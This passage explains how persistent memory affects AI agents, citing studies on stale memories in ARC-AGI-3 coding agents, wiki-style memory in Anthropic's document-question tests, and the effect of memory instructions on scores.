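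Old notes can mislead an agent even if they were correct when it wrote them. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined 4,786 scripts that agents wrote while playing a series of unfamiliar games. When a new task began, the agents stored new knowledge in a separate part of memory and did not reconcile it with the old. The stale memories sometimes made the new task harder.

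A structured memory helped in some of Anthropic's tests but not in others. A Korean-language summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports results for Claude Opus 5 on 25 questions about company documents. The answers met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone and 61% when the model also had a wiki that linked related information. On a task where most answers could be found in a single document, the wiki did not clearly help, and building and maintaining it took extra computation.

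The instructions for using memory also made a large difference. According to Lorica, more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one experiment, but stronger models often managed their memory better with broad goals than with detailed rules. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and memory, so a developer who changes the model needs to run the no-memory comparison again.
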